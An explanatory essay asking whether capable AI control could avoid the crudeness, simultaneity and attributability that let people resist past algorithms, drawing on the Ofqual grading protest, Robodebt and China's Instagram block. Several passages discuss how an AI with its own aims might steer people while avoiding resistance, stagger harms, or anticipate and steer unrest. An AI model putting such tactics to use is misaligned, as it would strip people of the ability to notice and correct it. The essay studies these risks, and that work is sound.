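# Whether capable AI control would lack the features that made past algorithms resistible

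## What the question is and why it arises

Public bodies and companies use algorithms to decide what people get, such as a grade, a loan or a wage, and what they see on their screens. Some of these systems have provoked mass protests. Richardson's *Elbowed off the Pavement* recounts how students demonstrated in London in August 2020 against an algorithm that had marked down about 40 per cent of A-level results, the school-leaving grades that decide university places in England. The government gave way on the third day.

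Other systems influence large numbers of people without giving any of them something to protest about. During the 2010 midterm elections in the United States, Facebook ran an experiment on 61 million users. Some saw a plain reminder that it was election day, and others saw the reminder with small pictures of friends who had clicked "I voted". In *We're building a dystopia just to make people click on ads*, Tufekci (2017), a sociologist who studies social movements, cites research estimating that showing the pictures once brought out 340,000 extra voters. No voter could tell whether they were one of the 340,000, because the effect showed up only in a comparison between the two groups of users. Facebook disclosed the experiment afterwards. Raising turnout did no obvious harm, but a platform that raised it among one candidate's supporters would have been just as hard to catch.

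AI systems may become much better than past scoring rules at prediction, tailoring and persuasion. Capable AI control, as the term is used here, means the shaping of what many people get, do or believe by such systems, whether or not anyone intends it. The question is whether people could still organize against it. One line of argument says that they might not, because the algorithms that people have brought down had four features that a more capable system could lack:

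- *Crude*: the rule makes errors that people can see. Cameras in Amazon's delivery vans penalized drivers for unsafe driving when they had done nothing unsafe, one of many cases that DeVrio, Eslami and Holstein (2024), in *Building, Shifting, & Employing Power*, collected.
- *Discrete*: the harm comes as a distinct event. A bank's refusal of a loan reaches the applicant in a letter with a date on it.
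- *Simultaneous*: the harm hits many people at once. A whole year-group of students received its grades on one day in August.
- *Attributable*: someone can be blamed. Users who found racial bias in Twitter's image-cropping tool knew which company to press, and Twitter changed how it used the tool.

A harm becomes a grievance when people see it as unjust and as somebody's doing. Seeing the errors and knowing who is responsible help people view it that way. When the harm hits thousands of people on the same date, they can more easily find out that they share the grievance.

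### The argument from the four features

Tufekci gave an early version of the argument. A supermarket puts sweets beside the till at the eye level of small children, and the sweets are the same for every family, so anyone can see the trick. An online system can work out each person's particular weakness and address it on a private screen, where the neighbours cannot see it. People who live under open terror, she argued, know it, hate it and resist it, whereas people whom a system manipulates one at a time may never learn that it is happening. Set out as premises, the argument runs:

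1. When people have resisted an algorithm together and won, its decisions were crude, discrete, simultaneous and attributable, and their resistance needed those features.
2. Capable AI control could do without all four.
3. So capable AI control could go unresisted, even by people who would object if they saw what it was doing to them.

The case for the second premise takes the features one at a time. A system that predicts better makes fewer absurd mistakes for people to photograph and share. Personalization, which means using data about each person to treat them differently, lets a system act on people at different times and in different ways. Responsibility can become unclear when it is split among a model's developer, the firm that deploys it and the person who accepted its suggestion. *Individual Disempowerment through an Advice Channel* (2026) describes how a system that can only talk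 might come to steer its user without any dated event. The system gains control as the user stops second-guessing it, and its own answers cause that loss of caution. A check before launch that no single answer can do much harm would therefore miss the danger.

The first premise is weaker than it looks because "needed" can be read in two ways. If resistance required all of the features, a controller could prevent it by removing any one. If the features only made resistance quicker and easier, a system without them would still face resistance, though slower and patchier. Collections of past cases cannot show which reading is correct. DeVrio and colleagues assembled 96 documented cases in which people responded to algorithmic harms they perceived. Their collection can show what the resisted algorithms had in common, but it excludes harms that nobody perceived, which are the cases that would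 test the premise.

The argument also leans on an unstated assumption, that nothing else about capable AI control would do the work the four features did.

### The opposing view

Critics make two claims against that assumption. The first is that a system shaping the pay, news or prospects of millions of people leaves traces common to them all, even if it treats no two of them alike. They see the same company's name on the screen, see the same trades shedding workers, and find nobody to appeal to. If control were slight enough to leave no such traces, it might not count as control.

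The other claim is that people will find a focal grievance in whatever traces the system leaves. A focal grievance is one so widely and visibly shared that people use it to decide when to act and against whom. People who want to act together but cannot confer look for what the economist Thomas Schelling called a focal point, an option that each expects the others to choose because it stands out. It need not be the worst harm or a fair summary of the harms. A chief executive's careless remark or one well-publicized death could serve.

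The fullest statement of the opposing view is *Why do we need social singularity?* by Jedlička (2026), a philosopher at the Czech Academy of Sciences. He criticises scenarios in which humanity gradually loses control to AI. He argues that they show society sliding towards catastrophe without meaningful opposition because they include the feedback that makes matters worse but omit the feedback that would slow the slide. He draws on the Thomas theorem, an old sociological principle that people respond to a situation as they interpret it. For example, depositors who believe that a sound bank is failing will withdraw their money and make it fail. Applied to AI, the principle means that the cause the public settles on for a wave of layoffs matters more for politics than the true cause. This is a problem for the argument from the four features, because even if a system makes its effects untraceable,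 the public can still blame it for them, or for effects that someone else caused.

Jedlička's other psychological mechanism is reactance, the urge to restore a freedom that seems threatened. It supports his position less, because people must first notice the threat. His historical examples have a similar limit. The Luddites, English textile workers who broke machines in 1811 and 1812, could see the machines and had an employer to blame, and he grants that the direct impact of such revolts was often short-lived. He also concedes that events could follow the gradual scenarios for a long time before unrest erupted, and that a sufficiently advanced AI might anticipate the unrest or even steer it. His case is good evidence that people would resist at some point, but much weaker evidence that they would resist in time.

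Others reached a similar optimism more directly. Within two days of the government's reversal on exam grades, *‘Fuck the Algorithm’* (Meadway, 2020) and *Why 'Ditch the algorithm' is the future of political protest* (Amoore, 2020) both presented the students as the model for future protests. *Sleepwalk bias, self-defeating predictions and existential risk* gives a general reason to distrust forecasts of passivity. It defines sleepwalk bias as the habit of underestimating how far people will act to avert a disaster. Its examples include Marx's expectation that the ruling classes would do nothing to avert a revolution and the fear that computers would fail at the start of the year 2000. However, the computer case had a deadline that everyone knew, so it is weak evidence about a danger without one.

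### Designed control and unintended drift

The argument depends on whether anybody is trying to avoid resistance. In designed control, a government, a company or an AI system with its own aims shapes people's lives while taking care not to provoke them. Such a controller can study past protests and avoid what provoked them, for example by correcting obvious errors, staggering the timing and sending letters in a contractor's name. But carrying out a plan involves documents and accomplices, so a single leak can reveal an event, a culprit and a large group of victims all at once.

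In drift, many people and firms adopt AI for ordinary reasons, and their combined choices take control away from most people. Nobody is hiding anything, so clumsy errors may stay visible, but no single person or firm caused the loss of control, so there is no obvious target for blame. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (2026) reports a similar distinction by Bales. AI systems may actively exercise power over people (domination), undermine people's power to get what they want (incapacitation), or play the key role in settling humanity's future (disenfranchisement). Domination suggests a controller, while incapacitation and disenfranchisement could happen without one.

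Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) give the best-known account of drift in *Gradual Disempowerment*. They argue that economies, cultures and states serve human interests tolerably well for two reasons. People deliberately steer these systems by voting and choosing what to buy, and the systems need human labour and thought to run, so they have to keep people fed, educated and reasonably willing. AI that replaces human labour and thought weakens both. The systems may then drift away from what people want, and a loss of human influence in one spreads to the others, because economic power buys political influence and shapes culture, and both feed back into the economy. By the end of this process, people can no longer meaningfully command resources or influence outcomes. This could happen even if no AI system seeks power and each one does exactly what its operator asked.

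Kulveit and colleagues ask whether people would notice the shift and coordinate to stop it, and answer "not necessarily". Growth and apparent prosperity could mask the shift while people's share of economic decisions shrinks. Attempts to use one system to protect people from another face the same pressures. For example, a state that hands out AI-generated wealth to its citizens no longer depends on their taxes. AI could also give states unprecedented influence over culture and behaviour, which might make it harder for people to coordinate. A state with automated police might predict and shut down unrest before it exerts any pressure, so protesters would lose their leverage, meaning their ability to make those in charge worse off if they do not give way.

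The claim about coordination bears most directly on the four features, but it is among the less developed parts of the paper. Kulveit and colleagues expect people to experience culture more and more through AI intermediaries that select and personalize it, which could leave them with fewer common reference points. But they also expect AI to speed up the spread of polarizing narratives and extreme ideologies, which have often drawn crowds into the street.

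Later papers extend the account but do not test whether it is true. *Policy myopia as a mechanism of gradual disempowerment in Post-AGI governance* (2026) describes an end state in which people keep their votes and formal authority while actual power has moved elsewhere, without malice, a sudden jump in capability or open suppression. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) warns that people might miss small losses of control until they had already ceded authority. *Who's in Charge?* (2026), a study of everyday use of AI assistants, suggests more concretely that people will probably compete with other people who work alongside AI before they compete with autonomous AI. Someone who loses a job to a colleague with better tools may not think of AI as the cause.

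Most of the replies depend on people having time to respond. *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, a set of rough notes on the paper, argues that if the process is slow, people can study it as it happens, with AI to help them, and respond far better than they could in advance. If everyone were losing power, everyone would have a strong reason to stop it. Assuming AI systems are properly aligned with human aims, the notes rate that outcome as about a tenth as likely as catastrophe from misaligned AI or extreme concentration of power in a few human hands. The figure is a guess. If a small elite instead kept its power while everyone else lost theirs, there would be people to blame after all, even though the change came about through drift. The notes also sketch a world in which people do gradually lose power, and most of them have stopped wanting AI that tells them the truth about what is happening.

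A similar disagreement appeared years earlier in the discussion under an essay, Christiano (2019), *What failure looks like*. Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher, thought that when things went wrong, the footage people used to judge their AI systems might still look fine, and that people would need facts beyond human comprehension to see the problem. Carl Shulman replied that people with fairly well-aligned AI would use it to build better AI, and would together largely reverse problems such as manipulation for clicks.

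Other commentators see public distrust of AI as a safeguard. They say people are already wary of AI and would react once its power became obvious. They may be right, but Kulveit and colleagues can accept this and still hold that AI's power would become obvious only after protest had stopped working, so the two sides disagree about timing.

### What counts as resistance

The strength of the claim that AI control would be "unresisted" depends on what people might do to resist it. DeVrio and colleagues found 169 separate responses in their 96 cases and sorted them into nine types, but did not try to rate how well each worked. Five broad kinds are enough for this question, and some depend more than others on the four features.

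Evasion means staying inside a system and working around it. Food-delivery riders in China, for example, ignore the platform's suggested route when they know a faster one. A rider can do this alone, without a shared grievance, so evasion would probably remain possible even if control were highly personalized. But evasion leaves the system in place. Hotel guests who manipulated their review scores to correct Booking.com's ratings still could not give a score below 2.5. A person can also exit alone, by logging out of Facebook or quitting a data-labelling job, if there is somewhere else to go.

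One person can start a lawsuit, but there must be a defendant and a harm that a court will recognize. Organized protest, including strikes, is the hardest because each person has to expect that others will turn up. Uber and Lyft drivers managed it when they switched off their apps together to feign a shortage, which pushed up fares. Voting is easier because the law fixes the day, but voters still have to connect what has happened to them with a choice on the ballot.

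The argument from the four features is therefore mainly about organized protest, and to a lesser degree about voting and the courts. For those kinds of resistance, the path from a harm to a system's withdrawal has six steps:

1. Noticing: people become aware that something has harmed them.
2. Timing: enough of them become aware at about the same moment.
3. Comparing: they learn that others have suffered the same thing.
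4. Blaming: they settle on somebody responsible.
5. Coordinating: each comes to expect that enough others will act.
6. Winning: their action costs those in charge more than giving way would.

People do not always take the steps in this order. Hatred of a company can lead its customers to compare bills that none of them had thought to question, and a lawsuit can uncover a harm that nobody had felt. A controller who could permanently block one step would stop the protest only if people had no way around it.

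## Crude rules: the exam-grading protest of 2020

England's exam-grading model had all four features, and students got rid of it within days. It was also simple enough to explain in full. That makes it a good case for asking how much its crudeness mattered, and whether people would have put up with a more accurate model.

On 18 March 2020 the education secretary, Gavin Williamson, cancelled that summer's exams because of Covid-19. Students still needed grades, and ministers wanted the overall pattern of grades to stay close to earlier years. Ofqual, the exam regulator for England, asked teachers for the grade each student would most likely have got in each subject, and for a ranking of the students.

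The teachers' grades were high. According to Ofqual's *Executive summary* (2020), almost all the teachers the regulator interviewed had generally predicted how students would do on a good day. Accepting their grades would have raised the share of A-level entries at A*, the top grade, from 7.7 per cent in 2019 to 13.9 per cent. Some schools were also more generous than others, so students would have gained from having an optimistic teacher. Ofqual therefore had a respectable reason to adjust the grades.

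### How the model worked

Ofqual's *Awarding GCSE, AS, A level, advanced extension awards and extended project qualifications* (2020), a report of more than 300 pages that came out on results day, sets out the method. Except in small classes, the model used the teachers' rankings and ignored their grades. A school's past results largely decided how many of each grade its students could get, and the ranking decided who got them. For each subject at each school, the exam boards followed four steps:

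1. They took the school's results from 2017 to 2019 and worked out what percentage of students had reached each grade or better.
2. They adjusted those percentages for the ability of the current class, judging it by GCSEs, the exams that students in England take at 16.
3. They gave out the grades from the top of the teachers' ranking downwards, matching the percentages as closely as whole students allowed.
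4. They shifted the grade boundaries for the whole country to bring the national results near a statistical prediction. Students close to a boundary were the first to move.

The second step used this formula, once for each grade:

P = c + r × (q − p)

- *P* is the percentage of the current class who should get that grade or better.
- *c* is the percentage of the school's past students who did.
- *q* is the percentage of the current class who would reach the grade if they did as well as students with similar GCSEs across the country.
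- *p* is the same prediction for the school's past students.
- *r* is the share of students whose GCSE records the boards could find, for the past students or the current class, whichever share is lower. It runs from 0 to 1 and shrinks the adjustment when records are missing.

If the current class has better GCSEs than its predecessors, *q* is larger than *p* and the class gets more high grades.

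In Ofqual's own example, 6.7 per cent of a school's past students had got an A*. The national data predicted 6.5 per cent for the current class and 5.2 per cent for the past students, a difference of 1.3 points, and *r* was 0.89. So *P* is 6.7 + 0.89 × 1.3, or 7.9 per cent. In a class of 35 that is 2.8 students, and the first three in the ranking got an A*. The same calculation at the bottom of the scale gave a U, which is a fail, to whoever was ranked last, because 4 of the school's 89 earlier students had failed.

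The model could be just as hard on a strong student. Imagine a school where none of the last 75 students in a subject got an A*, so *c* is zero. This year's class of 25 resembles the earlier ones except for one brilliant student, whose GCSEs put her in the top tenth of A-level students nationally. In Ofqual's illustrative figures, a student in that group has a 36 per cent chance of an A*. She adds 0.36 of an A* to the prediction for the class, which makes *q* about 1.4 percentage points higher than *p*. With *r* at 0.9, *P* comes to 1.3 per cent, or about a third of one student, which rounds to zero. Even if her teachers ranked her first and gave her an A*, she gets an A at best unless the final national adjustment lifts her.

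Past results are a poor guide to a class of four, so Ofqual made an exception for small classes. It measured size by the harmonic mean of the current entry and the school's total entry over the earlier years, an average that stays close to the smaller of the two numbers. If this average was below 5, students got their teachers' grades. The weight of those grades fell steadily from 100 per cent at 5 to zero at 15, and they had no weight above that. For a class of 6 at a school with 18 past students, the average is 9 and the teachers' grades count for 60 per cent.

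Because teachers had graded generously, this exception helped the students it covered. Of the schools that entered anyone for Latin, 72 per cent had classes small enough to get the teachers' grades outright, and at another 25 per cent those grades counted in part. For psychology the shares were 8 and 20 per cent. At private schools the share of grades at A or above rose by 4.7 percentage points on 2019, against 0.3 points at sixth-form and further-education colleges, a difference critics could see without statistical expertise. Ofqual attributed such gaps to the variation seen in a typical year and found no evidence that the process had introduced bias. Yet the year before, no type of school's share had changed by more than 1.9 points.

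### From results day to withdrawal

Scotland's government had already dropped a similar adjustment after an outcry, restoring teachers' grades on 11 August. The next day Williamson promised students in England that they could appeal using the result of a mock exam, a practice paper sat at school.

A-level results came out on 13 August. Ofqual's figures cover 718,276 entries, each one student's grade in one subject. The model lowered 39.1 per cent of the teachers' grades, or about 281,000. It lowered 35.6 per cent by one grade, 3.3 per cent by two and 0.2 per cent by three or more. It raised only 2.2 per cent. University places depended on these grades, and the admissions service later said that 15,000 applicants had lost their first choice because of them.

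On 15 August Ofqual published the conditions for appeals based on mock exams, then suspended them within hours. Students were demonstrating by then. A notice on Ofqual's *Letter to Heads of Centre* (2020) dates the decision to award teachers' grades instead of the calculated ones to 17 August. Students could keep their calculated grade if it was higher, as Ofqual's *Summer 2020 results analysis* (2020) confirms. The head of Ofqual resigned on 25 August.

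The harm was discrete, since each student received grades on a date known in advance and university offers depended on them. It affected a whole year-group at once, and sudden harm tends to lead people to protest. Blame might have been harder to settle, because ministers set the aim, Ofqual designed the model, the exam boards ran it and teachers supplied the rankings. But protesters blamed ministers and the model well before the prime minister spoke of a "mutant algorithm". The model was also crude, but its mistakes were not people's only objection.

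### What the chant did

The protest's best-known line was "fuck the algorithm". Benjamin (2022) traced its history on social media in *#FuckTheAlgorithm*. Artists had used the phrase for years to complain that Instagram or YouTube was hiding their work, and the hashtag had been on Twitter since at least 2011. Its use jumped in February 2016, when Twitter changed the order in which people saw posts. Those users had a shared complaint, a date and a company to blame, but they failed, so these three of the four features were not enough to win.

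In August 2020 protesters used the phrase "fuck the algorithm", previously aimed at online platforms, against a government decision. Some scholars thought this was the wrong target, since people had chosen to use the model and the real causes were political. Benjamin replies that the protesters understood this. They also swore at the education secretary, the prime minister and the Conservative party, and their placards included "I'm a student not a statistic" and "people not postcodes". The students were objecting to a rule that tied their prospects to where they had gone to school.

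Benjamin explains the chant's effect using the media scholar Taina Bucher's idea of an "algorithmic imaginary", which is how people understand and experience algorithms in everyday life. Many people came across the exam model only through coverage of the protest. The chant gave them a short name for a complicated arrangement of ministers, regulators and old exam results, and it connected the students with campaigners who already opposed unfair algorithms elsewhere. Staff at Stanford's hospital used the same chant in December 2020 to protest against an algorithm that put senior staff, many of them working from home, ahead of younger front-line medics for the Covid-19 vaccine. Managers said that the algorithm had not worked as intended, but they eventually accepted responsibility in public.

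This evidence consists of selected posts and press comment. It shows how the meaning of the phrase changed, but it cannot show that the chant influenced the government.

Benjamin also draws on Kemper and Kolkman's (2019) idea that transparency leads to change only if there is a "critical audience", people able and willing to use information about how an algorithm works. Kolkman (2020) found that public bodies using algorithms rely more on a model's credibility than on anyone's ability to explain it. The exam model lost its credibility quickly because it had an unusually good critical audience. Hundreds of thousands of students and parents had a reason to read about it, teachers could compare its grades with their own, and lawyers were preparing challenges. Statisticians had been interested for months. The Royal Statistical Society had offered to help with the model but withdrew when it saw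 the confidentiality agreement Ofqual wanted its experts to sign.

This audience also had something easy to criticize. Ofqual had wanted, among other things, a method that was simple to explain, to build confidence. Anyone could repeat the explanation that your grade depends on how other people did at your school. A personalized system that weighed different facts about each student might be just as open to inspection but attract less criticism, because no single objection would apply to everyone.

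### Would a more accurate model have been accepted?

A student could complain about the model because of an *error*, meaning a grade different from the one they would have got in the exam, or a *loss*, meaning a correct grade that was worse than they had expected. Better prediction reduces errors but not losses, and any model that held grades near the level of earlier years would have produced a great many losses in 2020.

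By a rough estimate from Ofqual's figures, a perfect model would have lowered the right grades, which matters, but would have disappointed more people than Ofqual's model did. Averaged over all entries, the teachers' grades were about half a grade higher than the 2019 results, and Ofqual's model took off about 0.4 of a grade. If the students of 2020 were about as good as those of 2019, a perfect model would have had to take off the full half grade. With cuts of the same typical size, it would have lowered nearly half of all entries instead of 39 per cent.

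Even under Ofqual's model, the year-group as a whole did better than the one before, and the share of grades at A or above rose by 2.4 percentage points. This was little comfort to students, who compared their results with the grades their teachers had predicted on their university applications and with the offers they held.

Errors were also common. Ofqual tested the model by using it to predict the 2019 results, which were already known. Ofqual reports that in 51 of 55 A-level subjects, excluding schools with fewer than ten entries in the subject, more than 90 per cent of predictions fell within one grade of the real result. But a student can lose a university place by a single grade. Ofqual's charts of exact matches go no higher than 80 per cent, so at least one prediction in five was wrong in every subject. The test was also easier than the real task. Teachers had not ranked the 2019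 students, so Ofqual used the order in which those students had actually finished, which assumed that teachers could rank a class perfectly.

Suppose a far better model had been available, and that its errors were as likely to be too high as too low. Among 718,276 entries they would still add up:

| Share of grades that are wrong | Wrong grades | Grades that are too low |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | about 144,000 | about 72,000 |
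| 5% | about 36,000 | about 18,000 |
| 1% | about 7,200 | about 3,600 |
| 0.1% | about 720 | about 360 |

An error rate of 1 per cent would be remarkable for a prediction of exams that nobody sat, but it would still leave 3,600 grades too low. One good example is enough for a newspaper story. So greater accuracy alone would not stop a national system from making mistakes that people could complain about.

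Yet hardly any of those students could have proved that their grade was wrong. Ofqual wrote "We will never know" about students who believed they would have done better in an exam. People could, however, see the strange cases, such as the roughly 25,000 grades that were two or more below the teachers' judgement, and the rule that had produced them. A better model might have made such cases rare, but Ofqual had none in 2020. It had tried more elaborate statistical methods, and the simple one predicted best.

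Ordinary exams suggest that inaccuracy was not the only reason for the 2020 protest. Ofqual found that normal marking gives students the grade the senior examiner would have given at a range of rates similar to the model's rate of exact matches. The two figures measure different things, and the model's came from that easier test, but real exams evidently produce many wrong grades too. Many students also get lower grades than their teachers predicted, because the predictions are too optimistic every year. These students are upset when results come out in August, but most do not protest.

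Students most likely protested because the model based their grades largely on what other people had written in earlier years. An exam grade, even a wrong one, is based on something the student wrote. A student could believe the model was right on average and still find it intolerable. A more accurate model using the same kind of evidence would not have answered that objection, so it would be wrong to read the protest as a demand for better statistics.

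A model that judged each student on her own coursework would have been easier to defend. Disappointing grades might have felt more like those of an ordinary exam year, and the slogan "people not postcodes" would not have applied. The exam case therefore gives the argument from the four features some support, but not for the usual reason. A capable system would be harder to protest against mainly because it could give each person a reason that seemed to be about them, and less because it made fewer errors.

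### How much results day explains

Scotland had an exam scandal in August 2000 that involved no grading model. Students had sat their exams as usual, but the Scottish Qualifications Authority, which was handling a new set of courses that year, mismanaged its data. Clerical mistakes and computer problems left thousands of students with certificates that were late, incomplete or wrong. There was a national outcry, the authority's chief executive resigned within days, and the Scottish Parliament held inquiries.

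Results day and visible mistakes can evidently cause an uproar even when nobody has designed an unfair rule. Most results days pass quietly, so the date cannot be the only cause. But because of the date, thousands of families in both years learned of the problems in the same week, while universities were filling their places.

In 2000 students wanted the authority to run the existing system properly, which it could do by finding the missing marks and sending out correct certificates. In 2020 the calculation had worked much as its designers intended, so correcting individual errors would not have helped, and students demanded that the government drop the model. Two cases twenty years apart cannot settle how much each factor mattered, but they suggest that the exam calendar explains much of the speed and size of the reaction, and that the grading rule explains why students wanted it abolished.

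### A replacement was ready

The government could give way quickly because the exam boards already had a teacher's grade on file for almost every entry, which could replace the model's grade. Students kept the higher of the two, so no student's grade went down. Waiting would have been risky, because GCSE results were due on 20 August and the model was about to set some 4.6 million more grades. Giving way also inflated grades and left leading universities with too many students for their places, but these problems came later and affected people who had no shared results day.

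Without the teachers' grades, ministers would have had to organize exams during a pandemic or leave universities without results, so they would have had a much stronger reason to wait for the protest to end. A similar fallback may be missing where AI has replaced the people who used to make the judgement. If schools had stopped asking teachers to assess their students some years earlier, the same protest could have taken place, but the government would have had no other grades ready to use.

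## Sudden harm and gradual harm

England's exam-grading model lowered about 281,000 grades in one morning. A controller who wanted to avoid the reaction that followed could spread the same amount of harm over several years by sending a few hundred letters a day. Each letter would still be a dated event, but the recipients would not all be angry in the same week. A controller could also avoid distinct events by letting pay, prices or service get slightly worse each month. There is better evidence on staggered letters, because two governments have sent them.

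### Why sudden harm brings people out

Sociologists have disagreed about how much the timing and manner of a harm matter. In *Resource Mobilization and Social Movements* (1977), McCarthy and Zald disputed the usual assumption that movements grow and shrink with people's grievances. They argued that every society always has plenty of discontented people, so discontent cannot explain why a movement appears in one year and not another. They attributed the timing to changes in resources such as money, organizers, free time and powerful allies. If they were right, a controller would gain little by staggering harm, because a lack of grievances is not what stops people from mobilizing.

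The accident at Three Mile Island, a nuclear plant in Pennsylvania, did not fit this theory well. On 28 March 1979 one of its reactors partly melted down, and more than 100,000 people temporarily left their homes. The sociologist Edward Walsh (1981) studied the nearby towns. The plant had been running since 1974 with little local opposition. Residents had about as much money and free time after the accident as before, but they now had a reason to organize. Walsh called this a "suddenly imposed grievance" and argued that sociologists should count such grievances as a cause of protest in their own right. He still thought resources mattered, because a national anti-nuclear movement already existed and local people could borrow its arguments.

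*Differential Paths to Political Activism* (Cable, Walsh and Warland, 1988) compared four protest organizations that residents had formed in response to the accident. The accident got people organized but didn't give them the means to keep the plant's undamaged reactor shut. Its owners restarted it in 1985, after opponents had fought for years to prevent it.

A shock does not always get people organized, either. In *The Political Construction of the Nuclear Energy Issue*, Koopmans and Duyvendak compared reactions to the 1986 Chernobyl disaster in West Germany, France, the Netherlands and Switzerland. The news reached all four countries at about the same time, but West Germans protested in large numbers and the French hardly at all. West Germany had a strong anti-nuclear movement ready to explain what the disaster meant, whereas the French movement had already faded.

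In a broader account published in the journal Mobilization in 1998, David Snow and three colleagues argued that people are most likely to protest when something disrupts the "quotidian", the routines and expectations of daily life that nobody normally thinks about. They described four kinds of disruption: an accident that upsets a community, an intrusion into places where people expect privacy or control, a loss of people's usual means of getting by, and a sharp change in how authorities treat them. Their explanation draws on a finding from psychology that people will take bigger risks to avoid a loss than to make an equal gain.

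This account explains why speed might matter even if the total loss is the same. A worker who loses a fifth of her income overnight cannot keep to her usual budget and still pay the rent. If she loses it over six years, she can give up one thing at a time, and her routine may never break down. McCarthy and Zald's objection still applies to slow losses, which leave many people discontented, but a sudden loss also gives those people an immediate reason to act.

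### The night China blocked Instagram

Comparisons between disasters are hard to interpret because the places differ in many ways. China's block of Instagram is easier to interpret, since researchers could observe the same population on the days before and after. The government imposed the block on 29 September 2014, three days after sit-in protests began in Hong Kong. The political scientists William Hobbs and Margaret Roberts (2018) used it to study how people respond when a government suddenly takes away something they use every day.

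Hobbs and Roberts collected Instagram posts that users had tagged with a location in mainland China. After the block, anyone posting from there had to be using a virtual private network (VPN), a service that gets around censorship by routing a connection through another country. The sample averaged 6,368 users a day before the block and 3,376 afterwards, or 53 per cent as many. Hobbs and Roberts roughly estimated that these remaining users represented between 8 and 16 million people.

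Many of the people who installed a VPN to reach Instagram had not used one before. One VPN app, VPN Express, rose from 1,229th to sixth place among iPhone downloads in China in a day. Their VPNs also let people reach sites that the government had blocked years earlier. Twitter sign-ups from the mainland rose by more than 600 per cent on the day Instagram was blocked, and large numbers of readers visited banned Chinese-language Wikipedia pages, including those on the Tiananmen Square crackdown of 1989.

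Hobbs and Roberts give two reasons to doubt that the Hong Kong protests caused this rush. Sign-ups did not jump when the protests began, and Twitter use did not jump in Hong Kong itself, where Instagram still worked. The new Twitter users were mainly trying to carry on a habit that the government had interrupted, rather than acting out of political anger. Almost 80 per cent of the first accounts they followed belonged to entertainers, artists or sports figures.

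It helped that everyone had the same problem on the same day. According to ChinaFile's *They Can Take Our Freedom, But They Will Never Take Our Instagram*, users of one discussion forum were at one point posting several new VPN tutorials a minute. Someone whose connection alone had failed would have had fewer people to ask.

The Chinese government blocked Google more gradually. After a dispute with the company in 2010, it slowed Google's services for years before blocking them outright in 2014. Hobbs and Roberts suggest that officials may have been weaning people off Google without giving them an urgent reason to get a VPN. This is plausible, but they did not measure VPN use during the slowdown, so their study shows the effect of a sudden block, while the effect of a gradual one remains an inference.

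A sudden change may also need to affect something people cannot easily replace. Instagram had no close Chinese equivalent, and the government did not punish people for using VPNs. Even so, almost half of Instagram's users gave it up, and within months the authorities had made VPNs harder to use. A crisis can have a similar effect without any new block. Chang, Hobbs and colleagues (2022) found in *COVID-19 Increased Censorship Circumvention and Access to Sensitive Topics in China* that more people evaded censorship when the pandemic made them follow the news closely.

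These were all forms of evasion, which people can do alone. To protest, they also have to find one another, and two welfare scandals show how long that can take when the harm arrives gradually, in individual letters.

### Robodebt

Australia pays unemployment and similar benefits according to what a person earns in each fortnight. From July 2015 the Department of Human Services used an automated system to look for people who had under-reported their earnings. The system divided a person's annual income from tax records evenly across the year and compared the result with what the person had reported. If the average was higher, the department asked for an explanation. Anyone who could not give one, or did not reply, owed the difference in benefits.

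The averaging produced false debts for anyone whose income varied. Suppose a woman is out of work from July to December, claims benefits and truthfully reports that she has earned nothing. In January she starts a job at A$2,000 a fortnight, and by the end of June, when the Australian tax year closes, she has earned A$26,000. Averaged over the year's 26 fortnights, that is A$1,000 a fortnight, so she appears to have hidden A$13,000 while on benefits. To clear herself, she has to find payslips that may be several years old.

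In *Prygodicz v Commonwealth of Australia (Robodebt settlement)*, Justice Beach (2026) put the unlawful debts at A$1.763 billion or more, against about 433,000 people. The government collected about A$751 million of this from 381,000 of them, partly by taking tax refunds and deducting money from later benefits.

The scheme ran for almost eighteen months, mostly on a smaller scale, before it became a national story. Just before Christmas 2016, about 40,000 people received letters, according to the Department of Social Services' *Closing ‘shameful chapter’*, an article by the Labor minister who had campaigned against the scheme in opposition. Intense press coverage began within weeks. Volunteers set up a website, #NotMyDebt, where people could post their stories and see how similar the stories were.

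Late on 6 January 2017, the *Sydney Morning Herald* published an article by the journalist Peter Martin explaining how dividing annual pay by 26 created false debts. Emails in the National Anti-Corruption Commission's *Operation Myrtleford* (2026) show that by noon the next day the prime minister had sent it to the responsible minister, who replied that the system did not simply average people's income. One official later recalled suggesting that week that the department declare a major incident and re-examine the scheme's assumptions, but her superior angrily refused.

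The department paused the system but resumed it after the Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about government, concluded in April 2017 that the system was lawful. The Commission found that a senior official had intentionally misled the Ombudsman's investigation. Government lawyers had warned as early as 2014 that averaging might not be lawful.

Meanwhile, people who appealed to the Administrative Appeals Tribunal, which reviewed decisions about benefits, repeatedly won rulings that averaging could not establish a debt. But the tribunal did not publish these first-stage rulings, so one person's win did not help others with the same problem. The department could cancel that person's debt and keep using averaging. The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023), a public inquiry, later recommended that the tribunal's successor publish such rulings when they raised significant points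 of law or policy.

Shame probably kept others quiet. In *Final report of the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme*, Prime Minister Albanese quoted the inquiry's finding that the scheme "made many people feel like criminals". Someone who hears ministers talk about welfare cheats and thinks she may have made a mistake on a form has little reason to mention the letter at work.

Lawyers eventually brought the separate cases together in a class action. Community Legal Centres Australia's *Robodebt Royal Commission report unravels systemic injustice, requiring urgent reform* credits legal centres, social services and grassroots activists with drawing attention to the scheme for years. In November 2019, in a test case Victoria Legal Aid had brought for Deanna Amato, the government conceded that her debt had no lawful basis. That month the government also stopped raising debts based on averaging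 alone, and the law firm Gordon Legal filed the class action on behalf of everyone affected.

The government refunded what it had collected, cancelled the remaining debts and paid a further A$112 million under a 2021 settlement. After Labor won the 2022 election, it set up the public inquiry, which uncovered thousands of documents that the claimants' lawyers had never seen. Two members of the class action used them to reopen the case. On 23 June 2026 Beach approved a second settlement of up to A$548.5 million, including A$475 million in compensation. The New Daily (2026) reports that about 125,000 people had registered for a share, and puts the scheme's total cost to the government at more than A$2.4 billion.

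People who repaid money can take a fixed A$1,750 without proving loss. Those who want more can submit evidence of how the debt affected them, and can receive up to A$50,000 for psychiatric injury. According to Services Australia's *New robodebt class action settlement*, Gordon Legal expects to make the fixed payments between October 2026 and March 2027 and to start on the individual payments in mid-2028, thirteen years after the scheme began.

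### The Dutch childcare benefits scandal

In the Netherlands it took even longer for separate cases to become a scandal. Working parents can claim a benefit towards childcare costs, and the tax authority pays it in advance. After the system began in 2005, the authority applied it as all or nothing. A parent who had received €15,000 but underpaid her own share of the bill by €300 could have to return the whole €15,000. If officials decided that she had acted deliberately or with gross negligence, they also refused her a normal repayment plan.

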